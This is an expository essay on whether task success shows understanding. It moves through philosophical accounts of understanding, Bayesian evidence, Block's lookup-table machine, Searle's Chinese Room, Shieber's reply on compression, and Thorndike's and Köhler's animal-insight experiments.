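# Whether success at a task shows understanding

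## Performance, understanding and what counts as evidence

Most philosophers start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge of a single fact. A person can know that it is raining and know hardly anything else about rain, but to understand why a coffee cup spilled, they have to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that knocked the table. Nobody can watch another mind make such a connection, so people judge understanding from what others do. Teachers set examinations, psychologists give apes and crows puzzles to solve for food, and AI researchers score their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

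A solver can reach a correct answer without understanding the task. A pupil may have learned a proof by heart, a trainer may have taught an animal the necessary movements one at a time, or a computer program may have the answer stored. Philosophers and psychologists have therefore long asked whether success at a task shows understanding, and AI has given the question practical weight. In *Machine understanding* (2026), a review of work in philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out that people's acceptance of an AI therapist could depend on what they think it understands about its patients.

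### Performance and competence

Performance is what observers see an agent do on a task, on a given occasion and under given conditions. Competence is the underlying capacity. An agent may succeed at a task because it has the competence, fail despite having it, or succeed without it.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle describes a boy who can tie a reef-knot but ties a granny-knot by mistake. Ryle thinks ordinary facts can show that the boy could have tied the right one: someone had taught him, he had practised, he usually got it right, he could spot and correct other people's bad knots, or he was ashamed of this one and put it right without help. One would also check that he was not panicking or feverish and that his fingers were not numb. Most of this evidence comes from other performances, and Ryle sees no need to look for a secret event in the boy's mind at the moment of tying.

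Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes the opposite mistake, taking a lucky success for competence. In his example, a pupil with no training in reading aloud looks at a written word and makes a sound that happens to be roughly right. A bystander says that the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. If the pupil goes on to get word after word right, the teacher will at some point say that he can now read. Wittgenstein argues that it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, because the change was in how he behaved over a stretch of words.

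Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022) builds the same caution into an account of intelligence, a related notion. On this account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is often enough general (appropriate in a variety of circumstances), flexible (changing suitably when circumstances change), goal-directed, and adaptive (changing in the light of what has happened to the system before). One or two successes are not enough if luck explains them better, and steady success at a single kind of task, such as recognising objects in pictures, is not enough either.

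### Understanding as an ability

If the evidence for a competence is mostly more performance, understanding may seem to be just the ability to perform. On the ability-based account, to understand something is to be able to do certain things with it, such as answer new questions about it.

The classic discussion is again Wittgenstein's. A teacher gets a pupil to write out a series of numbers, and after some effort the pupil continues it correctly. Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil must go before the teacher may say that he has mastered the system, and replies that nobody can state a limit. An imagined objector protests that understanding cannot consist in reaching the hundredth number, because writing the numbers only applies the understanding, which is itself the state that produces the correct use. Wittgenstein suspects that the objector is thinking of something like an algebraic formula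 from which the pupil derives the series. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, so having the formula does not determine what the pupil will write next. Wittgenstein insists that the application is "still a criterion of understanding".

In a second example, someone watches the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 appear and says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply written 41 without thinking much. Any of these can be enough for him to continue the series, but none of them is the understanding itself, because the formula could also occur to someone who did not understand it. Wittgenstein places the word "understands" close to "can" and to the mastery of a technique.

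Wittgenstein's remarks on understanding offer no definition and do not amount to a theory. Chen and colleagues treat him as a forerunner of the ability-based account because he denied that using a word properly requires a particular representation in the head. Ryle is blunter, writing in a sentence quoted by The Philosophers' Magazine that when we describe people as exercising qualities of mind, we are referring to their "overt acts and utterances themselves", and not to hidden episodes that produce them. The magazine warns against concluding that Ryle simply identified the mind with behaviour.

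Which abilities matter? The philosopher James Woodward has given one of the more exact answers, in a theory of explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, hold that a generalisation explains an outcome when it supplies answers to what they call "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Their example is a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser according to

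height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error.

The formula explains the plant's height, to a modest degree, if a gardener who gave the plant a litre more water would have got roughly the extra growth it predicts. It can do this even though it isn't a law of nature and will fail if somebody floods the pot. But it must hold under interventions, meaning changes to one factor that affect the outcome only through that factor, as in a controlled experiment. An account of understanding adds that to understand the plant's growth is to be able to answer questions about how it would grow under different conditions, including with amounts of water that nobody has tried.

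Alison Hills makes a similar demand on someone who understands why something is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the person must also have "cognitive control", the ability to manipulate the relation between a reason and a conclusion and draw further inferences from it. Believing that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy is not enough, since a person could take this on trust with only a dim idea of how the reason and the conclusion are related. Other philosophers cite the mechanic who understands engines and can therefore make sense of one he has never seen before.

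Critics reply that this does not set understanding apart. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge involves abilities too: a driver knows that the light is red only if he would have got the colour right had it been green. Kareem Khalifa holds that the abilities in question are ordinary ones that scientists use whenever they test one explanation against another. Both critics dispute Hills's view that the abilities make understanding a different kind of state from knowledge, but neither denies that people who understand can do things, so someone designing a test does not have to settle the dispute.

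### Understanding as having the right model

Wittgenstein's objector, who thought that understanding must be the source of correct use, has modern defenders. On their model-based account, understanding something consists in having the right internal representation or procedure. Dellsén, for example, holds in *Beyond Explanation* that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. The most familiar kind of dependence is causal, and a diagram with arrows from causes to effects is a simple picture of such a model. The missing arrows matter too, because understanding a system includes knowing which of its parts don't influence each other.

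Dellsén holds that understanding comes in degrees and grows with the accuracy and comprehensiveness of a person's model. These two can conflict. A physicist who imagines a surface without friction gives up some accuracy but may gain enough comprehensiveness to justify the loss. Context affects how much of each a person needs before others will say, without qualification, that the person "understands". Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that the account leaves out something scientific understanding often includes, an awareness of where one's model stops being reliable, such as the physicist's knowledge that real surfaces have friction.

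In the definition, Dellsén uses "grasp" as shorthand for whatever relation holds between a mind and its models, and leaves psychologists to find out what that relation is. If grasping a model turned out to consist in being able to use it, the account would be partly based on ability after all. Some philosophers openly hold that understanding requires both a representation and the ability to use it.

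Chen and colleagues describe a person who commonly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, although research shows that the person's brain encodes information corresponding to the law. Few would say this person understands the law. A representation that doesn't guide behaviour seems not to count as understanding, and an account that appeals to inner structure also has to specify which structure matters and how anyone could detect it. Researchers who look inside neural networks for "world models", internal representations that preserve the structure of some part of the world and guide behaviour, face both problems. The ability-based account has a different problem, because an ability extends beyond the finite set of performances anyone has observed. A system that has correctly predicted falls in a vacuum might understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. One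 reason to look inside the system is to find evidence of how far its ability extends.

### History and experience

Some philosophers think that neither the right ability nor the right model is enough for understanding. They add a requirement about how the system acquired the ability or model, or about what it is like to have it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first with an image classifier that labels a certain picture "class 949". One could examine which features of the picture drive the label, or which pictures receive it. But if we want to say that the label is about strawberries, it seems relevant that the training pictures were of strawberries and that the people who sorted them had strawberries in mind. In a second case, which isolates the role of history, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex. It has never talked with another Alex, who is similar in every relevant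 respect, though those conversations would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the program understands the first Alex and not the second must be relying on its history, because nothing else differs.

Philosophers of human understanding disagree over how much it matters whether someone acquired accurate beliefs by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a dyslexic reader with a book about the Comanche that is full of errors, every one of which the reader happens to misread as a truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the subject, because the resulting beliefs are accurate and fit together properly. Duncan Pritchard and others find that implausible and require a reliable source. Pritchard does allow some milder luck. For example, someone surrounded by misleading stories about a house fire,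 who happens to ask the one informant with the true story, can still understand why the house burned down. Coelho Mollo, by contrast, argues that a notion of intelligence should favour no origin, whether natural selection or design, because a notion that favoured one would exclude artificial systems before anyone had examined them.

A solver's history also matters simply as evidence. Even an examiner who thinks that understanding does not depend on how an ability was acquired will want to know whether the pupil had seen the exam paper beforehand, because that changes the best explanation of the mark.

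The second added requirement is conscious experience. It is most persuasive for subjects such as love or grief, where a person who has never felt the emotion seems to be missing part of it. Some philosophers extend the idea to imagination. Someone who has read that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may feel they understand the figure only when they see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. But the feeling of understanding is a poor guide. Henk de Regt argued that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly credits de Regt's distinction between the feeling and understanding itself with making understanding a respectable topic again in the philosophy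 of science. The influential philosopher Carl Hempel had been wary of the topic because bad explanations can also leave people satisfied.

### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues compare the accounts by means of two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of observations, with one distance for a fall of one second, another for two seconds, and so on. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula

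d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance in metres, t the time in seconds and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On a certain assessment LOOK-UP gives the correct prediction for 83% of the questions and EQUATION for 76%. The equation does worse because it describes an ideal fall without air resistance, whereas the table contains measurements of real falls.

For a fall of 3 seconds, EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 3² = 44.1 metres. LOOK-UP has an entry for 3 seconds, which may well be more accurate because EQUATION ignores the slight slowing from air resistance. For 3.5 seconds, EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 3.5² = 60.0 metres. LOOK-UP returns nothing because its table covers only whole seconds.

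The review describes two fictional scientists who agree on every fact about the two systems but disagree about which one understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it has the higher score, which Dr Benchmark considers at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because its inner workings capture something about how falling distances come about.

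On a model-based account, Dr Decode is right, because EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only separate pairs of numbers. On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on which ability is meant. If it is the ability to do well on this assessment, LOOK-UP wins. But most defenders of the account would want to include questions about new cases, such as 3.5 seconds, where EQUATION does better. The two accounts can therefore both favour EQUATION, for different reasons.

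A history requirement makes the comparison less clear. If people filled the table by timing real objects, LOOK-UP is directly connected to actual falls, including the effects of air resistance, and one might credit it with understanding something narrow, though hardly gravity. The example doesn't specify how EQUATION originated. A requirement of conscious experience does not distinguish the two systems.

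Hitchcock and Woodward's discussion of the law of free fall shows why being right at scattered points is worth so little. They write the law as h = 4.9t², where h is the height from which someone drops an object, then doctor it by adding the product (h − h₀)(h − h₁)… to the left-hand side. The product is zero at each of the chosen heights h₀, h₁ and so on, so there the doctored law gives the same answers as the real one. Suppose the chosen heights are 44.1 and 78.4 metres, which correspond to falls of 3 and 4 seconds. For a drop from 60 metres, the product is about 15.9 × (−18.4), or −293, which makes t² negative, so the doctored law gives no landing time. It is in effect a lookup table for the chosen heights. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such rules to a broken watch, which is right twice a day, and conclude that they explain nothing. They require a rule to keep holding when the values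 change to others near the actual ones.

They also answer Dr Benchmark's point about the scores. Accuracy and explanatory depth are different virtues, and in biology and the social sciences a shallow rule fitted to observations is often more accurate within its own range than a deeper theory. An explanation is deeper when it makes more of the dependence explicit. The formula with 4.9 in it fails on Mars as badly as the table does, because the strength of the Earth's gravity is hidden in that number. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also cover falls on Mars. A system that could work out g for itself would therefore understand falling better than one with g fixed at 9.8, even if the two had identical scores on every test on Earth.

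The two scientists disagree about whether success at tasks constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. A high body temperature, for example, constitutes a fever but is only evidence of an infection. On the model-based account, success can only be evidence, because the understanding lies in the structure that produced it. On the ability-based account, the full range of things that a system can do constitutes its understanding.

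No test covers the full range, however. When researchers give a system a few hundred reasoning problems and conclude that it can reason, they attribute an ability that goes well beyond those problems. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that most users of benchmarks treat scores as evidence, whatever their official view. The accounts permanently disagree only when all the evidence about performance is in. If somebody extended LOOK-UP to include an entry for every time that anyone could ever ask about, a defender of the ability-based account would have no objection left, but a defender of the model-based account would still object that the table doesn't represent how distance depends on time. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block built famous thought experiments on cases of this kind.

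### How much a success is worth

For any actual test, then, the useful thing to know is how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, supplies a measure. Suppose that a solver either understands the subject or has learned the answers by rote, and that the solver passes a test. In its odds form the rule is

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass if the solver understands) ÷ P(pass if the solver learned by rote),

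where P stands for probability and the odds are those of understanding against rote learning. The fraction formed by the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it contains everything that the pass contributes.

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the solver understands. On the first test, solvers who understand pass 95% of the time and rote learners 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass raises the chance that the solver understands to about 51%. On the second test, solvers who understand again pass 95% of the time, but rote learners only 10%. The ratio is 9.5, so a pass raises the chance from 50% to about 90%. Solvers who understand do equally well on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from how often rote learners pass. A success is evidence of understanding to the extent that it makes rival explanations unlikely.

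Repeating a weak test is a slow way to gather evidence of understanding. Even if each pass were independent of the others, a solver would need 42 passes in a row on the first test to match the evidence from a single pass on the second. A rote learner who has memorised the right material will also tend to keep passing. The probability that a solver who passes understands also depends on how likely understanding was before the test. If only one solver in ten understands, a pass on the second test raises that probability to about 51%, the same level that a solver who began at even odds reaches after one pass on the first test.

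A correct answer on the assessment is slight evidence that the system is LOOK-UP rather than EQUATION, because LOOK-UP scored higher. Suppose a tester considers the two systems equally likely and sees a correct answer to one question drawn at random from the assessment. The likelihood ratio in favour of EQUATION is 0.76 ÷ 0.83, which is less than one, so the probability that the system is EQUATION falls from 50% to about 48%. But a correct answer for 3.5 seconds would rule out LOOK-UP.

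It would at least rule out that table. But the odds form compares only the explanations that someone has thought to include, and a slightly better table might average the two nearest entries whenever it had none of its own. With the ideal values of 44.1 metres for 3 seconds and 78.4 for 4, it would give 61.25 metres for 3.5 seconds. That is about 2% too much, so an examiner who accepted answers within 5% would accept it. For half a second, the same method gives 2.45 metres, halfway between zero and the entry for one second, while the formula gives about 1.2, so a tester who had thought of this kind of table would ask about half a second.

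## Could a system behave perfectly and understand nothing?

If a lookup table had an entry for everything anyone might ask, no question could reveal that it was only a lookup table. Several philosophers have concluded that behaviour, however good, cannot guarantee understanding. The view they attack goes back to a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

### Turing's test

Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance over repeated trials. Turing saw that a machine might think in an inhuman way and so fail, much as a man pretending to be a machine would fail because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. He therefore treated passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

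*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) sets out the reasoning behind the Turing test. An agent that passes the test produces sensible replies, and an agent that produces sensible replies is intelligent, meaning that it can think or reason. Therefore an agent that passes is intelligent. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing "is intelligent" with "understands" gives an ability-based account of understanding.

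The premise that sensible replies are enough to show understanding needs refining before it is worth criticizing. Monkeys at typewriters might produce sensible replies by a very unlikely fluke. Human judges are also easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so if someone mentioned their father, it asked about their father. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

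Ned Block therefore strengthened the view before arguing against it. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defines intelligence, at least in conversation, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Responding sensibly by luck or winning a gullible judge's approval is not enough to have this capacity. People who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have it.

### A reply for every conversation

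Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. They might model that party on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast.

Someone types sentence A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the hour, only matching and copying.

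1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then every possible system with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine is possible, and it has the capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. Therefore the capacity is not enough for intelligence.

Block supports his verdict on the machine by pointing out that if it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's play is no evidence that he is clever. But Block ultimately considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because it copies. He says that an identical machine that came together by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. He does not require processing like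 ours, and would count Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott disputes the verdict. He starts with an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind and supposes that it is intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, replacing an instruction to do something three times with the same step written out three times. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, a mechanical process could in principle unroll the whole model into a gigantic set of if-then instructions equivalent to Block's list. No stage of the unrolling changes what the program does, and McDermott sees no point at which the intelligence could have disappeared.

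This does not prove that the table is intelligent, since a series of small changes can add up to a large one. On a model-based account, for instance, a table printed out from the free-fall equation would lack the understanding that the equation had. But McDermott shows how much Block's argument depends on an intuition. People who picture the machine tend to think of the simple search procedure, which obviously understands nothing, and overlook the enormous table.

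### The size of the table

The table would be enormous even if it covered only strings of 300 characters, which is a few lines of typing. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰⁰, or about 10⁴²⁹, such strings. Most are gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each character of English carries only about one bit of information, because the surrounding text makes it so predictable. That still leaves about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, strings. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one string per atom would take about ten billion universes.

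An hour allows far more possible conversations. Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰. McDermott assumes the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and finds about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Over fifty turns, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ paths through the conversation.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is a fair answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because one conceivable exception refutes a definition, whether or not anyone could build it. He adds that the machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, because its tapes could then fit inside a human head. Shieber rejects this because, according to modern physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

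### What a long conversation can prove

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but he thinks a test can still rule out Block's machine in practice. He borrows the computer science idea of an interactive proof, in which a questioner keeps setting unpredictable challenges until the chance of a bluff is negligible.

He first has to get from the replies a judge has seen to a general capacity. Suppose that a system can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning, and that a judge tries k of them at random. The probability that the system handles more than three quarters of these is less than

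e^(−k/16).

The probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000 trials. So a modest number of conversations can support a conclusion about a vast number that never took place.

Shieber then considers how much storage the table would need. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a table that covers even a fixed fraction of them must grow exponentially too. At one bit per character, a table of N bits can cover conversations of roughly log₂ N characters. Shieber assumes the universe can store a generous 10²⁰⁰ bits, which gives a limit of around 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the limit would be under five minutes. He returned to the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), and his summary in *in support of behavioral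 tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds. By the same formula, a table on a trillion-byte disk could cover conversations of about 43 characters.

Any physical system that passes a long, open-ended test must therefore generate its replies from something much smaller than a list of them, which means reusing the same parts in different conversations. In McDermott's example, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the system for the name. Block's table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, but a program can store whatever name it receives and use one branch for all of them. The judge has thus learned something about the system's inner organisation from its behaviour alone.

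The calculation depends on the judge's questions being hard to predict. If judges all ask similar questions, a much smaller table is enough. Shieber offers the interactive proof as an analogy, not as a formal result about human judges.

Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and say that we could explain how such a compact program held a conversation only by supposing that it contained abstract concepts and could learn and reason. This would mean that two programs could give identical outputs and yet only one have a mind, because its size grows moderately with the length of the conversation while the other's explodes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and finds it extremely interesting, but he does not endorse it and is reluctant to take a position on anything so weighty. He uses the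 table to argue more modestly that, since a finite table would pass any test of limited length, anyone who says that no computer could pass has to argue about the resources required.

### Whether compression is enough

A system can compress text without understanding much. Ordinary file-compression software shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns, and nobody thinks it understands the text. But Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing Turing's test, and proposes compression as an alternative measure of AI. Whether compression shows understanding therefore depends largely on how far a system compresses and what it can then do. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who treats understanding as a kind of compression, also includes abilities in his account, according to Chen and colleagues.

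Shieber's limit excludes only the complete table. Block suggests combining a smaller table with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. This hybrid would not have to be perfect, because people in a long test also get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott answers that nobody has a plausible list of tricks that would noticeably reduce numbers like 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. To shrink the table enough, programmers would have to deal with grammar, meaning and changes of topic, which would amount to serious AI research. His argument is persuasive for a demanding test, but it leaves open how much of what they built would count as understanding.

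Shieber describes a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once. It relays each judge's messages to the other, so each judge is talking to a person. The program would meet any reasonable limit on size, but it understands nothing. A tester can prevent this by cutting the system off from outside help, but that requires checking something besides the conversation.

Block's compact examples are harder to assess. A computer might simulate a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body, and so type whatever the philosopher would have typed. It would solve the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation would not need an exponentially larger machine. Block suggests that this computer would only be calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy, and he says much the same of computers that simulate a person's neurons or psychology. He calls the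 machines "arguably" unintelligent and admits he has not made the full case. Shieber reports that Block has since said the claim about simulating a person's psychology went too far. The simulations are much weaker counterexamples than Block's table because they would reproduce a great deal of the organisation of a human mind, which the table lacks.

A good conversationalist therefore needs compression, and finding it rules out one rival explanation. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and he says that some other argument against the test might succeed.

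### The Chinese Room

The best-known proposed example comes from John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which imagines a person who knows no Chinese locked in a room with a book of instructions. When messages in Chinese arrive from outside, the person identifies the characters by their shapes and follows the instructions to send back other characters. To Chinese speakers outside, the answers look like those of someone who understands the language.

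Searle's first premise is that the person does everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to manipulate symbols according to rules about their form. His second is that the person does not understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

Searle's conclusion goes much further than Block's. Block objects only to extremely simple processing, and he has argued against Searle elsewhere. Searle's argument, if it works, also applies to compact programs with an elaborate internal model of the world. It would therefore count against model-based accounts, at least those on which the right program is enough for understanding.

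Many critics give the systems reply. They argue that the person in the room does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor or a single brain cell to understand Chinese. If anything understands, it is the whole system, which includes the book and any notes. Searle answers that the person could memorise the book and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still would not know what any Chinese word meant.

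That reply overcomes the objection that Searle has looked at only one part of the room. But it works only if a person must understand whatever a system inside them understands, and his critics can deny this. McDermott notes that computers run programs on top of other programs, in several layers, so it may be impossible to choose one layer to compare with a person. He thinks Searle and Block both make the mistake of imagining a person doing the job of one part, then attributing that person's ignorance to the whole machine. On this view, someone who has memorised the book is running a second system, and questions in English reach only the original one. Searle's defenders may find it far-fetched that learning a rulebook could create another understander in the same head. The critics have only blocked his inference, and still need a separate reason to think that the system understands.

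The example is also easy to misjudge. Aaronson reports that critics complain Searle encourages readers to picture a very simple rulebook, like Block's table, when the program would have to be far more sophisticated. Chen and colleagues suggest that conscious experience also influences people's judgment. A Chinese speaker presumably has an experience of following the conversation that the person in the room lacks, which may explain why people credit only the speaker with understanding. Someone who doesn't think understanding requires experience would then have less reason to trust that intuition.

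### Dennett's view

Block and Searle both treat behaviour only as evidence of understanding, as coughing is evidence of a cold. Shieber contrasts this with fluency in Italian, where it would be silly to say that somebody who had chatted perfectly for an hour was only pretending to be fluent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that having a mind is like being fluent. He holds that a system has beliefs and goals if others can reliably predict its behaviour, across a wide range of circumstances, by treating it as having them. If they can, then in his view no hidden fact remains that would show whether the system really understands. He called Turing's test, as Turing conceived it, "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

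According to Block, Dennett accepted an amended definition, on which an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block regards this as a surrender, because it makes intelligence depend partly on inner processing. Block also objects that if the system has to avoid the explosion, human beings may not qualify, since our minds may only postpone it for long enough to get by. But if postponing it is enough, some version of his machine might qualify too.

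Shieber avoids the dilemma by comparing a system's storage with the length of the test, so that postponing the explosion through a long conversation counts but memorising a short one does not. Dennett would still have conceded that two systems could behave identically and differ in intelligence, but he gives up little in practice, because the system that his amendment excludes could not exist in our universe. Anyone who thinks an account of understanding should cover even impossible machines will side with Block, but there is much less reason to do so if the account only needs to cover systems that people might meet.

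### Proof and evidence

If Block is right about his table, sensible behaviour does not logically entail understanding. Such behaviour could still be good evidence of understanding, and his argument does little to show otherwise. A person's conversation doesn't logically entail understanding either, but Block doesn't treat this as a reason to doubt that other people understand. When an imaginary critic asks how he knows that human beings are not string-searching machines, he replies that the idea goes against common sense and that experiments in cognitive psychology provide overwhelming evidence against it.

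A lookup table with a reply for every possible conversation would pass every test, but it is physically impossible, so a tester can safely rule it out. A smaller table is much less likely than a system with some more general organisation to sustain a long, unpredictable conversation, so success in one is strong evidence of that organisation. Whether that organisation amounts to understanding depends on which account of understanding is right.

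If, as Searle argues, no program can produce understanding, then even a flawless conversation gives no reason to think that a computer understands in virtue of its program. This conclusion follows from his premises about programs, not from any weakness in conversation as a test. A stranger who talked for an hour in Chinese would still have given Searle excellent evidence of understanding the language. Shieber remarks that no amount of behavioural evidence will change the mind of someone who is already certain that machines cannot think.

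Real tests more often go wrong for ordinary reasons. McDermott described how the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test, usually gave judges only five minutes and asked them not to probe too sharply. Entrants recommended tricks that don't require a lookup table the size of the universe: inventing zany characters, asking the judges about themselves, and printing long prepared speeches to use up the time.

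Published conversations can also mislead, because a demonstrator who knows which topics a system handles well can keep to those. The transcript will look just as impressive as one from a probing interview. Only the questioner knows how freely the questions were chosen, so Shieber advises anyone who suspects a "cooked demo" to ask the questions themselves.

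## Sudden solutions in apes and people

A judge in a conversation can keep asking questions until a bluff becomes unlikely. Psychologists can't question a cat or a chimpanzee, so they have looked for signs of understanding in how an animal reaches a solution. Trial and error should improve performance gradually, whereas an animal that sees how a problem works might go from failure to success in a single step. Some researchers therefore treat insight, the sudden appearance of a complete solution, as a sign of understanding.

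### Thorndike's cats

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike turned this idea into a measurement. In experiments reported in *Animal Intelligence* (1898), he shut hungry cats in small boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door by pulling a loop, turning a button or pressing a lever, depending on the box. Thorndike timed the escape, fed the cat, put it back and plotted the times trial by trial.

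Thorndike's Cat 12 first took 160 seconds to escape from a box with a loop at the front. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it happened to catch the loop. Its next five escapes took 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds, and the last four of its 24 took 8, 6, 6 and 7. Thorndike thought the pleasure of escaping "stamped in" the successful movement while the useless ones died out. Psychologists now call this associative learning, the strengthening or weakening of links between stimuli, responses and rewards through experience.

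Thorndike argued that if the animals had any power of inference, some cat should have understood its situation, done the right thing and repeated it immediately in every later trial. Its times would then show "a sudden vertical descent". He found no such drop among his cats and dogs in any task hard enough to count. He excluded very easy tasks because one lucky success might be enough for an animal to learn a simple, obvious movement, as nearly happened with the lever box. A sudden drop is good evidence of reasoning only where associative learning would be unlikely to produce one.

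The relapses are stronger evidence than the slopes of the learning curves. Cat 1 had to press a thumb latch and push the door. It failed on its first trial, then escaped in 9½ minutes, in 1 minute 40 seconds and in 50 seconds. After that it failed on six of nine trials, the last of which lasted an hour. Thorndike pointed out that an animal that had worked out what to do should not have lost the solution after several successes.

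Thorndike also built a box that had no mechanism for the cats to understand. He opened the door himself, for some cats when they licked themselves and for others when they scratched themselves. The cats learned this too, and the lick gradually shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out. If the door stayed shut after one of these feeble licks, the cat did not immediately repeat it, although it would have repeated a push on a latch. Thorndike said he did not know why.

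The gradual curves are weaker evidence than he supposed. A Japanese review by Sadahiko Nakajima, *「洞察的」問題解決行動に関する行動分析学的視点* ("A behaviour-analytic view of 'insightful' problem solving"), reports the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's objection that the animals could not survey the whole problem. In one box, for example, a string ran over two pulleys to a bolt. An animal that could understand a mechanism if it saw the whole of it might still have to fumble in such a box, so a gradual curve does little to distinguish it from an animal that only forms associations.

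Thorndike allowed that apes and monkeys might be different from other animals. He bought a monkey to find out whether it would imitate, but after two months it was still too wild to test.

### Köhler's chimpanzees

Köhler was a founder of Gestalt psychology, which emphasised how people and animals perceive organised wholes. He worked with chimpanzees on Tenerife and described them in *The Mentality of Apes* (1925). Unlike Thorndike, he usually put everything an animal needed in plain view.

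Köhler gave a small stick to Nueva, one of his subjects, who had been at the station for three days. She scraped the ground with it and dropped it. Ten minutes later he put bananas outside her cage, beyond her reach. She grabbed at them, whimpered and threw herself on her back. About seven minutes after the bananas appeared, she suddenly looked at the stick, stopped moaning and used it to pull them in, placing the tip behind them straight away. When the test was repeated an hour later, she picked up the stick much sooner, and on the third test she picked it up immediately.

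In another test, Köhler nailed fruit to the ceiling of a room that contained a wooden box. Six young chimpanzees jumped for it but could not reach it. One of them, Sultan, gave up, paced about, stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the fruit, climbed on and leapt. The whole test took about five minutes, but only a few seconds passed between the pause at the box and the first bite of banana.

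Köhler was mostly interested in the first success, whereas Thorndike's curves chiefly record what happens after it. Köhler opposed the theory that an animal makes unconnected movements and only those that happen to succeed are kept. On that theory, the order of the movements has nothing to do with how the objects are arranged. Köhler replied that his chimpanzees rarely moved at random while they were trying to get food. They often paused and looked around, then carried out the solution as one smooth action. A colleague who believed in the chance theory came to watch Sultan and was most impressed by the pause after three failed attempts, when Sultan slowly scratched his head and studied the scene.

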